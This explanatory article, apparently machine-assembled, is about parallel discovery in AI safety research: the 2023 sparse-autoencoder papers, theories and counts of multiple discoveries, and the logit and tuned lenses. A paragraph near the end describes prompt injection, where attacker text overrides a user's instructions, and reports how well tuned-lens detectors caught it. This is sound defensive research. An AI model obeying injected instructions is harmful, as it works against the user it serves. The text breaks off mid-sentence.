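# Parallel Discovery in AI Safety: When Independent Researchers Match or Precede the Frontier Labs

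## What counts as a parallel discovery, and the concepts the cases use

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Many of the people who do it work outside the companies that build the most capable systems, and several times they have reached a result at about the same time as one of those companies, or before it. On 15 September 2023, five researchers, none of them at a large AI company, posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Sparse autoencoders are small networks that split a language model's internal numbers into pieces a person can interpret. Nineteen days later, on 4 October, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a paper on the same idea, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023).

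A parallel discovery occurs when two or more groups reach the same or nearly the same result without any of them copying the finished result from another. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called a discovery made independently more than once a "multiple" and one made only once a "singleton". Most of the difficulty in applying these terms is deciding what counts as independent.

### Four grades of independence

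The strictest grade is *no contact*, which means neither group had access to the other's papers, drafts or people. For example, *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and later scientists unknowingly made them again. AI safety has few cases as clear as this because the field is small and much of its work goes straight onto the open web.

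Two groups have a *common ancestor* when both built on the same earlier paper, post or tool. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition* listed three strategies for a problem in interpreting neural networks, and both 2023 papers follow the same one. Bricken and colleagues describe the outside work as an independent investigation that responded to *Toy Models*. Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence that the field as a whole was close to a result, because it may only mean that many researchers took the same direction from one widely read paper.

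An even closer grade of contact is *shared people or conversations*, where someone read both drafts, moved from one group to the other, or talked to both. Acknowledgements are often the only public trace. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn for feedback on earlier versions of their paper, and Jermyn is a core contributor to Anthropic's paper. The acknowledgement rules out "no contact", but we can't tell from it whether ideas travelled between the groups, or in which direction. A case should take the grade of its closest known contact, so the 2023 pair belongs here even though the two papers also have a common ancestor.

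In *open follow-up*, the later group knows the finished result, cites it, and repeats or extends it. This does not count as parallel discovery. The September 2023 paper is itself partly a follow-up. Its authors credit an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge with motivating their work, and Sharkey is an author of both.

Any such grade is provisional, because some contact leaves no trace. In peer review, for example, reviewers read a submission weeks or months before the public does and can be tempted to use what they read. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, tells its reviewers not to use the ideas, code or results they see until these become public.

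Memory can also mislead people about whether their work is independent. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, discusses cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes an idea from a forgotten source for a new one of their own. In his example, the statistician W. Allen Wallis and his co-author Harry Roberts numbered the tables in their 1956 textbook by the page on which each appeared, and thought the practice was new. An economist then wrote to point out that a 1932 handbook had already done this. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his own office, and that he did not recall ever opening it but might well have looked at it once and forgotten. An author's sincere statement of independence is therefore good evidence, but not conclusive.

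### What can serve as a priority date

The 2026 reviewer guide for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) offers a working rule for how close in time two results must be. It treats papers as contemporaneous if they came out within two months of the conference's deadline, and does not require authors to compare their work with them. Authors also need not compare their work with papers that exist only as preprints, whatever their date. The rule sets which comparisons authors must make, but it does not show that they worked independently, since two months is long enough for a researcher to read the other's work.

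There are several kinds of dates, and each can mislead. Much safety work first appears as a *forum post*, usually on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. A post is public and dated, but its author can edit it later under the old date. When Cunningham and colleagues cite the Sharkey report from the Alignment Forum, they sensibly record the day they read it. Posts also tend to be incomplete, and a reader who already knows the answer can mistake a hint for a full result.

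*Preprints* are firmer evidence of priority. Researchers post them on arXiv, a public server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints in the life sciences, physicists accept an arXiv posting as proof of priority because it is time-stamped, public and widely cited. But authors can revise their preprints, so only version 1 gives the opening date, and only for claims it already contained. The September 2023 paper had a second version on 19 September and a third on 4 October, the day Anthropic published, so anyone who used the third version's date would treat the two results as simultaneous.

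A *workshop or conference paper* has a submission date, an acceptance date and a meeting date, often months apart, and it is not always clear which one a citation gives. The reference list of *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) dates both of the 2023 papers to October, so it doesn't show which came first. Papers from workshops, the small meetings attached to big conferences, are even harder to date because some workshops publish no proceedings.

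*Private reports*, such as a draft sent to colleagues or a funder, can prove that someone had a result early if a record of the message survives. They can also weaken another group's claim to independence, because everyone who received the draft is a possible route by which that group learned of the result.

The *internal lab result* is the hardest concept to use, as a case from outside safety research shows. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) credits an internal research model with a faster method for a standard logic problem than most theorists had thought possible. The model found the core of the method on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic posted the paper on 27 October, a day after OpenAI released its own solution. Samoilova (2026), in a Russian news article titled *Models of OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, reported the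 two results as independent. Anthropic's internal date is ten days earlier than OpenAI's release, but the fair comparison would be with OpenAI's internal date.

Strategy can also affect when researchers publish. Merton noted that because science rewards originality, researchers are secretive early on but also publish too soon in order to stake a claim. A lab that waits for a polished paper and an outsider who posts a rough result the same week may have been equally far along in the work. The safest approach is to compare the dates of the earliest public versions that contain the result, and to use private dates as supporting evidence.

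### Who the researchers are

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works mostly on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. EleutherAI began as a volunteer collective on a chat server and trains language models that anyone can download and study. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors for several months; some of those mentors work at frontier labs. University groups consist of professors and their doctoral students and postdocs. Unaffiliated researchers work outside any institution and support themselves through grants, savings or another job.

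People often hold several of these roles at once. The September 2023 paper had five authors. Three listed EleutherAI, and of those, one also listed MATS and another a student-scale safety centre in Bristol. The fourth worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the fifth listed no affiliation. They acknowledged grants from two philanthropic funds, computing from the cloud company CoreWeave and free model credits from OpenAI. "Independent" therefore means that no frontier lab employed the researchers or directed their work, though they may have had other ties to the labs, such as these credits.

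### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all the cases concern language models, and nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Most of this research relies on the account of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The *embedding*, a table that the model learned in training, supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model from EleutherAI, and tens of thousands in the largest models. Each token has its own *residual stream*, which starts as this vector.

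The stream then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Each has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part computes something from the stream and adds the answer back in:

$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, each attention "head" scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions into that token's stream. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", attention is how information about Bob can reach the final word. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector out into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear rule such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies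 the result back down to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the *neurons*.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the *unembedding* turns the stream at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only the embedding and the unembedding. Its predictions would depend only on the current token, so the best it could learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any subtler prediction depends on what the layers add to the stream.

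Because the layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and every layer output so far. It also has no natural axes, since rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have no special reason to expect a single entry of the vector to mean anything, so they look for meaning along any direction in the space.

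This vocabulary is itself a common ancestor, because two teams that both learned to think in these terms were already somewhat likely to ask the same questions. The Bau Lab, a university group, teaches that the 2021 paper introduced the idea of the residual stream, but Elhage and colleagues did not claim their points were new and traced the design back to earlier networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group.

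### Activations, directions and features

An *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. A *direction* is a fixed vector, or list of numbers, in the same space, and how far an activation extends along it can represent a concept. One measures this by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

Suppose activations had only four entries and the direction for "this text is in French" were $d = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, which has length one. A French sentence produces the activation $(2,\ -1,\ 3,\ 0)$, so its reading is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. An English sentence produces $(-1,\ 2,\ 0.5,\ 1)$, so its reading is $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$. Any cut-off between $-0.2$ and $3.6$ separates the two sentences.

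A *linear probe* is a classifier that learns such a direction and the cut-off from labelled examples. If it does well on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

*Steering* gets closer to an answer, since it changes the model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. Adding $4d$ to the English activation above gives $(1.4,\ 2,\ 3.7,\ 1)$, and the French reading rises from $-0.2$ to $3.8$. If the model now continues in French, the direction has some causal role. A related method copies strengths from one run to another. Cunningham and colleagues run the model on two sentences that differ in one name, say Bob and Vanessa, and edit the activation $x$ from the first by

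$$x' = x + \sum_{j} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is a direction, $c_j$ is its strength in the first sentence and $\bar{c}_j$ its strength in the second. They then measure how near the output comes to what the model produces for the second sentence.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature more strictly, as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept that a person can describe in ordinary language. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether features are really the parts a model is made of or just a convenient way for people to describe it, and comparing who found what first doesn't depend on the answer.

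Many neurons stand for more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can store three features as directions spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is on at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two readings are $-0.5$. Setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. When two features are on together, each reads only 0.5 because they interfere with each other. When all three are on, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition can therefore be useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are on at any one time.

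## How often discoveries are made more than once: theory and counts since 1922

If scientists in general often make the same discovery independently, it is less surprising when an outside researcher matches a frontier lab. Sociologists have argued for a century about how common such repeats are. For most of that time they worked from lists of famous cases, which prove that repeats happen but don't show how often.

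### Lists, and the claim that discovery is inevitable

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", based on a list of inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The list has 148 entries, according to a summary of the article on AcaWiki, a wiki of academic papers. Merton rounds the number to "some 150". Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, although nobody can know in advance what it will be.

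Many people had noticed the pattern before them. Merton's partial list includes the historian Macaulay, the philosopher Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein. The theory of multiples had therefore itself been discovered several times, and Merton complained that each rediscoverer had taken it no further than the last.

In a 1961 paper, Merton went further and argued that multiples are the normal case and that singletons need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts that part of Merton's evidence was scientists' concern for priority, which makes sense if they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon. On this view, many recorded singletons would have been multiples if the other scientists working on the problem had not dropped it once one of them solved it.

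Almost nothing could count against this argument, because a repeated discovery confirms it and so does an unrepeated one if we assume that rivals were close behind. Merton saw part of this problem in 1963, when he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others worked on it and failed. He still thought genius mattered, because although other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, it would have taken many of them to do so.

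### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and, later, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton suggested that chance could explain the repeated discoveries on the same lists. Price pictured blindfolded people reaching at random for apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get two or three, and some get none, even though all are equally ripe.

Suppose that $n$ researchers each have the same small chance $p$ of making a particular discovery, and that none of them affects the others. On average $\mu = np$ of them will make it. When $n$ is large and $p$ is small, the probability that exactly $k$ of them do so follows the Poisson distribution:

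$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\,\mu^{k}}{k!}.$$

A list of multiples contains only cases with $k \geq 2$, so we can't read $\mu$ off it directly. But the ratio of triplets (three discoverers) to doublets (two) is enough, because most of the formula cancels:

$$\frac{P(3)}{P(2)} = \frac{\mu^3/3!}{\mu^2/2!} = \frac{\mu}{3}.$$

Merton's list is usually quoted as having 179 doublets and 51 triplets, which gives $\mu = 3 \times 51/179 \approx 0.85$, so $P(0) = e^{-0.85} \approx 0.43$. The other rows use the same $\mu$.

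| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Number the formula implies | Number on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 490 | none, by definition |
| 1 | 36% | 419 | none, by definition |
| 2 | 16% | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 4% | 51 | 51 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 13 | about 34 |

If this model is right, Merton's counts undercut his conclusion. Random attempts at discovery produce many doublets and triplets while leaving 43% of the discoveries within reach unmade. Singletons outnumber multiples by 419 to 243, and most can be explained without assuming that rivals were beaten to them, because nobody else happened to attempt the same discovery.

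But the model fits less well than it appears to. We chose $\mu$ to match the doublets and triplets, and the first two rows are extrapolations to cases that no list of multiples could contain, so only the last row tests the model. In that row, the formula gives 13 and the list has about 34. (The 34 depends on the length of the list, which later writers report as either 264 or 261.) The people who compile such lists also find famous repeats more easily than obscure ones, which may distort every row.

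In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared Merton's list with 1,434 multiples that Simonton collected over a decade, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified from citations. All four datasets contain more large multiples than a Poisson distribution predicts.

The formula gives every possible discovery the same $\mu$, but ideas surely differ in how many people pursue them. Letting $\mu$ vary corrects the tail. Suppose, for illustration, that about 1,570 ordinary ideas average 0.62 discoverers each and 80 popular ones average three. This mixture gives almost exactly 179 doublets, 51 triplets and 34 larger multiples. In it, researchers miss 54% of the ordinary ideas and 5% of the popular ones. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, so the 43% is better read as showing that multiples are compatible with many missed discoveries than as an estimate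 of how many were missed.

Li and colleagues nevertheless side with Merton. They consider discoveries inevitable because they arise from their historical context, whatever the shape of the curve. Their citation data support this less than they suggest. They looked for papers that displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old. Their score for this is

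$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k},$$

where $N_i$ later papers cite only the new paper, $N_j$ cite both it and its references, and $N_k$ cite only the references. They took 12,564 heavily cited papers with $D$ above 0.2 and grouped those whose most-cited reference was the same. Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's of 1937, for example, both displaced Kurt Gödel's of 1931.

Grouping papers in this way guarantees that they have a common ancestor, and the score does not show that their authors worked independently. Li and colleagues also give the structure of DNA as an example, saying that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson had seen one of the X-ray photographs from Franklin's work before he and Crick built their model.

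### Whether news of a discovery prevents repeats

The Poisson model also assumes that a second researcher is just as likely to make a discovery after the first has announced it as before, which can't be true where people read each other's papers. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner addressed this in two 1983 papers, including "Multiple discoveries in science: A test of the communication theory". Their model added negative contagion, in which each discovery lowers the chance that the same discovery will be made again, and they argued that it described the historical counts better than the Poisson model did. Simonton published a critical analysis of their model in 1986.

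The data have long tails, with more large multiples than negative contagion would predict. By the time three people have made a discovery, a fourth has probably heard of it, so negative contagion should make the largest multiples rarer. Communication may still suppress repeats, but if so, differences in how many people pursue each idea seem to matter more.

Better evidence comes from abrupt changes in communication, several of which the economist Matt Clancy reviews in *How common is independent discovery?*. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them private until it granted a patent, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by only 5–15%. Official secrecy therefore did not cause most of the overlap, though inventors may have missed published applications because patents are hard to search.

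The First World War is a harsher test of whether discoveries are inevitable. It split scientists into two camps, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85%. The titles of the two camps' papers grew less alike with each year of the war. If discoveries were inevitable, the camps should have kept making the same ones separately.

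American and Soviet mathematicians drifted apart in the same way during the Cold War. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and learned in 1990 that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously transform American research. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or Americans had found them too.

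These cases suggest that communication discourages researchers from repeating finished results they can read, but also makes them more likely to take the same next step because they start from the same papers and problems. A field in which everyone reads the same posts and uses the same tools could therefore have many near-simultaneous results and few late rediscoveries.

### Counts with a denominator

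To calculate how often discoveries are made more than once, researchers must count all the ideas in a population, including those that only one person had. The studies that Clancy collects use very different populations.

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Of these, 63% said that someone had anticipated ("scooped") them at least once in their careers, and 16% said more than once. Career totals combine many projects, so a more useful figure is the 1.2% who said they had already been scooped on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being scooped over a whole project is about 2.5%. These figures rely on scientists' own judgement of what counts as the same result.

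Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had data closer to a census. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The database keeps the structure confidential until the paper appears. The deposits show when two teams had finished closely related work before either had published. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins.

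Hill and Stein also found that most scooped teams still published, and that their papers received about 20% fewer citations than the winners' papers. This penalty is smaller than scientists expect, and it grows as the gap between the two publications widens. These teams had completed the work before they learned that they had lost, so the figure is weak evidence of the penalty for somebody who starts a project after the answer is public.

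Deryc Painter and colleagues built a dictionary of the technical terms used in evolutionary medicine up to 2006, then looked for new terms in papers from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new terms that stayed in use for at least one later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, and Clancy thinks the true rate could plausibly be 2–3%. A shared new term is also weaker evidence of parallel discovery than a shared protein, because two people can borrow a term from another field and use it for different purposes.

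Michaël Bikard's method produces a much lower figure. He reasoned that when later authors habitually cite two papers side by side in the same bracket, the papers probably report the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The ratio of pairs to papers is roughly 0.04%, which is not a usable rate because most papers could never have qualified. Each paper needs at least five citations, and at least three of the papers that cite the pair must be available in full. Writing for INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard stresses that his method depends on how science allocates credit. Journals sometimes print two similar papers next to each other so that their authors share the credit, and the pairs he finds are largely ones that the field already treats as equals.

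The lowest rate comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to file, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to determine who had invented it first. The 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014 amount to about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful applications from the matching period, even if every one was a true case of simultaneous invention. Clancy's rough upper bound for later reinvention is much higher, at 8% of patents over a decade, but he puts little weight on it. He bases it on how often examiners cite an old patent when they reject a new application.

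The best estimates for a typical scientific result cluster around 2–3%, which implies that it might be decades before someone else reaches an abandoned idea. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), by Brian Potter, reports a much higher rate for major inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and researched each one's history. He found that for 105 of them (55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38%), more than one inventor had succeeded or come close.

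Potter tried to exclude copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both worked out how to vulcanise rubber, for example, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter mostly accepted historians' judgement when they called two efforts independent.

Much of the gap between 3% and 38% comes from what the studies count. Hill and Stein count a case only when two teams had finished the same protein before either published. Potter also counts near-misses, and his broader category has no time limit. It includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs filed for its own patent. Lilienfeld probably never built one. The larger difference is that Hill and Stein included nearly every protein anyone solved, while Potter began with inventions that changed history.

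### Why important ideas repeat more often

Several of the same datasets show that repeats concentrate among important ideas. In Hill and Stein's, proteins that two teams solved at once brought their papers an average of 26 citations over five years, against 17 for proteins with a single discoverer. Because a race might itself draw attention to a result, Hill and Stein also predicted each protein's citations from what anyone could have known before starting, such as whether it occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. More groups worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

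Researchers can see roughly where the rewards are and go there, which raises the expected number of discoverers. Potter adds that inventors who face the same problem also draw on the same materials and techniques, which pushes them towards similar solutions. Stainless steel had seven independent discoverers in four countries. Corrosion was an expensive problem at the time, so anyone who stumbled on a steel that didn't rust could see its value.

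An idea whose importance shows only in hindsight therefore has less protection, because few people are looking for it, and if one of them gives up there may be nobody else. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley argues that almost all significant technologies have two or more near-simultaneous inventors, and that those with only one are often the product of an accident or a botched experiment. This fits the mechanism well, because researchers can't compete to make an accidental discovery. But his "almost all" is hard to reconcile with Potter's count, in which more than 60% of major inventions had no second success or near-success.

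Potter is less worried about overlooked ideas than Clancy is. His list includes discoveries such as electrical induction, whose importance became clear only later, and the rate of multiples across the whole list is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate inventions whose importance people recognised in advance from the rest. A timeline of historic inventions also leaves out important ideas that nobody found, so it can't show how many there are.

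### Machine learning

Most AI safety research is machine learning research, which differs from structural biology in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Authors post preprints within weeks, thousands of people work on the same few models, and the field has no equivalent confidential database showing who had finished what.

*More of the same?* (2026) searched papers in eight fields, including machine learning, for passages that closely match passages in other papers. About a quarter of the papers from 2025 contained such a passage. The matches included 139 pairs of papers expressing the same scientific idea, 5.38 times the 2015–2020 yearly average of about 26. The general rise in similarity also appears in a second database that overlaps little with the first. Most of the matching papers did not cite each other, but this does not establish independence, because authors may have borrowed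 without credit or got the same suggestion from the same AI writing tool.

A study of machine learning alone suggests that repeated discoveries are rare. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. He borrowed his method from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn's *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which uses the citation network to give each paper a "future vector" that summarises the research building on it. Two papers that report the same discovery should lead to similar research, so their vectors should be nearly identical.

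Kim and colleagues found 18,417 candidate papers this way and checked 80 of the most cited by hand. Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries of some kind. But in 30 of those, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which leaves 34 with an independent counterpart.

Huang's search began with 483,809 pairs of papers from the same year with similar vectors. Removing pairs with an author in common made little difference. Requiring each paper to have at least three citations from other ICLR papers cut the number to 334, and requiring both to belong to an identifiable topic cut it to 162. Only four of those pairs were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics. He suggests that preprints turn would-be parallel discoveries into sequential ones, because the second group reads and cites the first group's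 paper. He also suggests that topics may turn over so fast that one of two rival papers soon becomes the standard reference, and that papers may often resemble each other only because they aim at the same benchmark.

The preprint explanation is plausible and fits the effect communication should have, but the count supports it only weakly. The citation requirement removed more than 99.9% of the candidates, and it would remove a real pair as readily as a false one if either paper had few citations within the conference. In a later check, Huang also treats two papers as independent only if neither cites the other. Kim and colleagues did nearly the opposite, identifying their 34 independent cases from authors' acknowledgments of their counterparts. Careful authors often mention concurrent work, and Huang's check would exclude their papers for citing it. The only same-topic pair that passed the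 check was a paper on the geometry of fitting objects together and a benchmark for robot hands, which do not sound like the same discovery.

A conference archive also doesn't cover all the places where safety researchers publish. The outside group's 2023 sparse-autoencoder paper later appeared at ICLR, but Anthropic published its own on a company-run website, so Huang's method could not have counted the two as a pair.

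## Reading a model's intermediate predictions: from the logit lens in 2020 to the Jacobian lens in 2026

The earliest case began as a forum post, so a count of conference papers would also miss it. In August 2020, a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post described a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Academics used the same method within months, two groups improved on it in the same month of 2023, and Anthropic based a large study on a version of it in 2026.

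### The logit lens

nostalgebraist worked with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its largest version has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token. Before the unembedding scores the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the model normalises the stream, which means rescaling it to a standard size. The logit lens, named after these scores (logits), applies both steps to the stream $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

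$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, the lens treats everything that the later layers add as zero. It needs no training, unlike a linear probe, so anyone with the model's weights can use it.

nostalgebraist tried it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type. By the middle layers the model's eventual answer usually ranked near the top, and the later layers refined the order. After "GPT-3, an aut", for example, one intermediate layer's top token was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive".

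To nostalgebraist's surprise, the intermediate streams almost never decoded to the input token. After one layer, the stream already looked more like the output than the input. However, two commenters suggested also measuring the distance from the input, and the new plots showed that some input tokens, such as a rare "plasma" that the model would later need to copy, still kept a fairly high rank.

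The post also explained that the logit lens works because neighbouring layers tend to use the same coordinates. They do so because each layer only adds to the stream, and a common training penalty on large weights encourages many small updates. But a model could rotate its stream at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, and the logit lens would then return gibberish.

### The same readout in academic papers

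Four months later, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used effectively the same method in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They worked at Tel Aviv University, the Allen Institute for AI and Cornell Tech, and were studying the MLPs, which they call feed-forward layers. They argued that each neuron recognises a pattern in the text and then adds a vector that favours certain next tokens. To see how these additions build up into a prediction, they multiplied the residual stream at each layer by the output embedding matrix and applied a softmax. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the top token in the bottom few layers matched the final prediction about a third of the time, and the share rose quickly from layer 10.

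Their reference list does not include nostalgebraist, even in a revision from September 2021. That alone proves little, but they arrived at the readout while studying a different question, and there is no sign that they took it from the post. This looks like a parallel discovery. The forum post came four months earlier, and neither work came from a frontier lab.

Academic researchers then continued their line of work separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), credited the readout to the 2020 paper and applied it to the vectors that single neurons write. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Turning up ten vectors that promoted harmless concepts cut the rate of toxic text by 47% on prompts chosen to provoke it. *Analyzing Transformers in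 Embedding Space* (2022), by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and two colleagues, read model weights in the same way. The top tokens for one vector included "pioneering" and "strengthens", and those for its negative included "pointless" and "stupid".

Engineers decoded early layers for a different reason, to save computation. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), Tal Schuster and colleagues turn each layer's state into a distribution over tokens and skip the remaining layers once a confidence score passes a threshold. Such "early exit" methods predate nostalgebraist's post, but they generally involve training the model, or an added classifier, to exit early. The logit lens works without this training, which makes it useful for studying existing models.

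Mor Geva is an author of three of these four academic papers, and Tal Schuster (not the Roei Schuster who co-wrote the 2020 paper) gave feedback on two of them. Because the papers share people as well as ideas, they are better counted as one line of work than as several independent discoveries.

### Why the logit lens fails on some models

nostalgebraist found the first limits. A notebook from May 2021 tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open family from EleutherAI, and it extracted little of use there. Keeping the model's last layer in the readout helped, though only partly.

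The logit lens can misread what a model is leaning towards. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding scores "cat" by the first and "dog" by the second. At layer 10 the model represents a leaning towards "cat" as $(0, 3)$. The later layers add $(3, -3)$, so the final stream is $(3, 0)$ and the model predicts "cat". The logit lens at layer 10 leaves out what the later layers add, so it returns "dog". If the later layers also add $(5, 0)$ whatever the text, the lens leaves that out too and underrates "cat" on every text.

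Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found both problems in real models. They measured the constant error by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the model's own averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. They also found that the coordinates drift with depth. A few entries have enormous variance in some layers but not in others, and even without these entries, the statistics of two layers differ more the further apart the layers are.

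The lens's top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers of BLOOM, a large open multilingual model, and of the smallest version of Meta's OPT. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist had seen the input disappear rapidly, so that pattern does not hold for transformers in general.

### Two repairs in March 2023

Belrose and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, fixed both problems with the *tuned lens*. They freeze the model and give each layer its own "translator", a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which they apply before the logit lens:

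$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the example above, $A_\ell$ would swap the two entries and $b_\ell$ would be $(5, 0)$. Each translator starts out as the identity, which changes nothing, so training begins from the logit lens. The researchers then run ordinary text through the model and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens}}\big)\Big],$$

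the average divergence between the model's final distribution and the decoded one, which is zero when they match. The target is the model's own output, right or wrong, which gives the translator no incentive to learn facts about language that the model doesn't know. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

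They tested the tuned lens on six model families, with models as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. It was much less biased than the logit lens and consistently better at predicting the actual next token. To check that it relied on the same information as the model, they found the directions that most affected the lens's predictions at one layer of Pythia 410M and erased them from the model's own activations. The more a direction affected the lens's predictions, the more erasing it changed the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

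The tuned lens was also used to detect prompt injection, in which text from an attacker overrides the user's instructions. A detector that looked for unusual sequences of layer-by-layer predictions was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. An existing method that used only the middle layer's activations did as well on those five, worse on one other task, and better on two. The results were therefore stronger evidence that the layer-by-layer predictions contain a signal of prompt injection than that the lens is needed to detect it.

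*Jump to Conclusions* (2023), by Alexander Yom Din, Taelin Karidi, Leshem Choshen and Mor Geva, appeared the same month with nearly the same idea. It also replaces the later layers with one matrix per layer, but fits the matrix by linear regression, choosing

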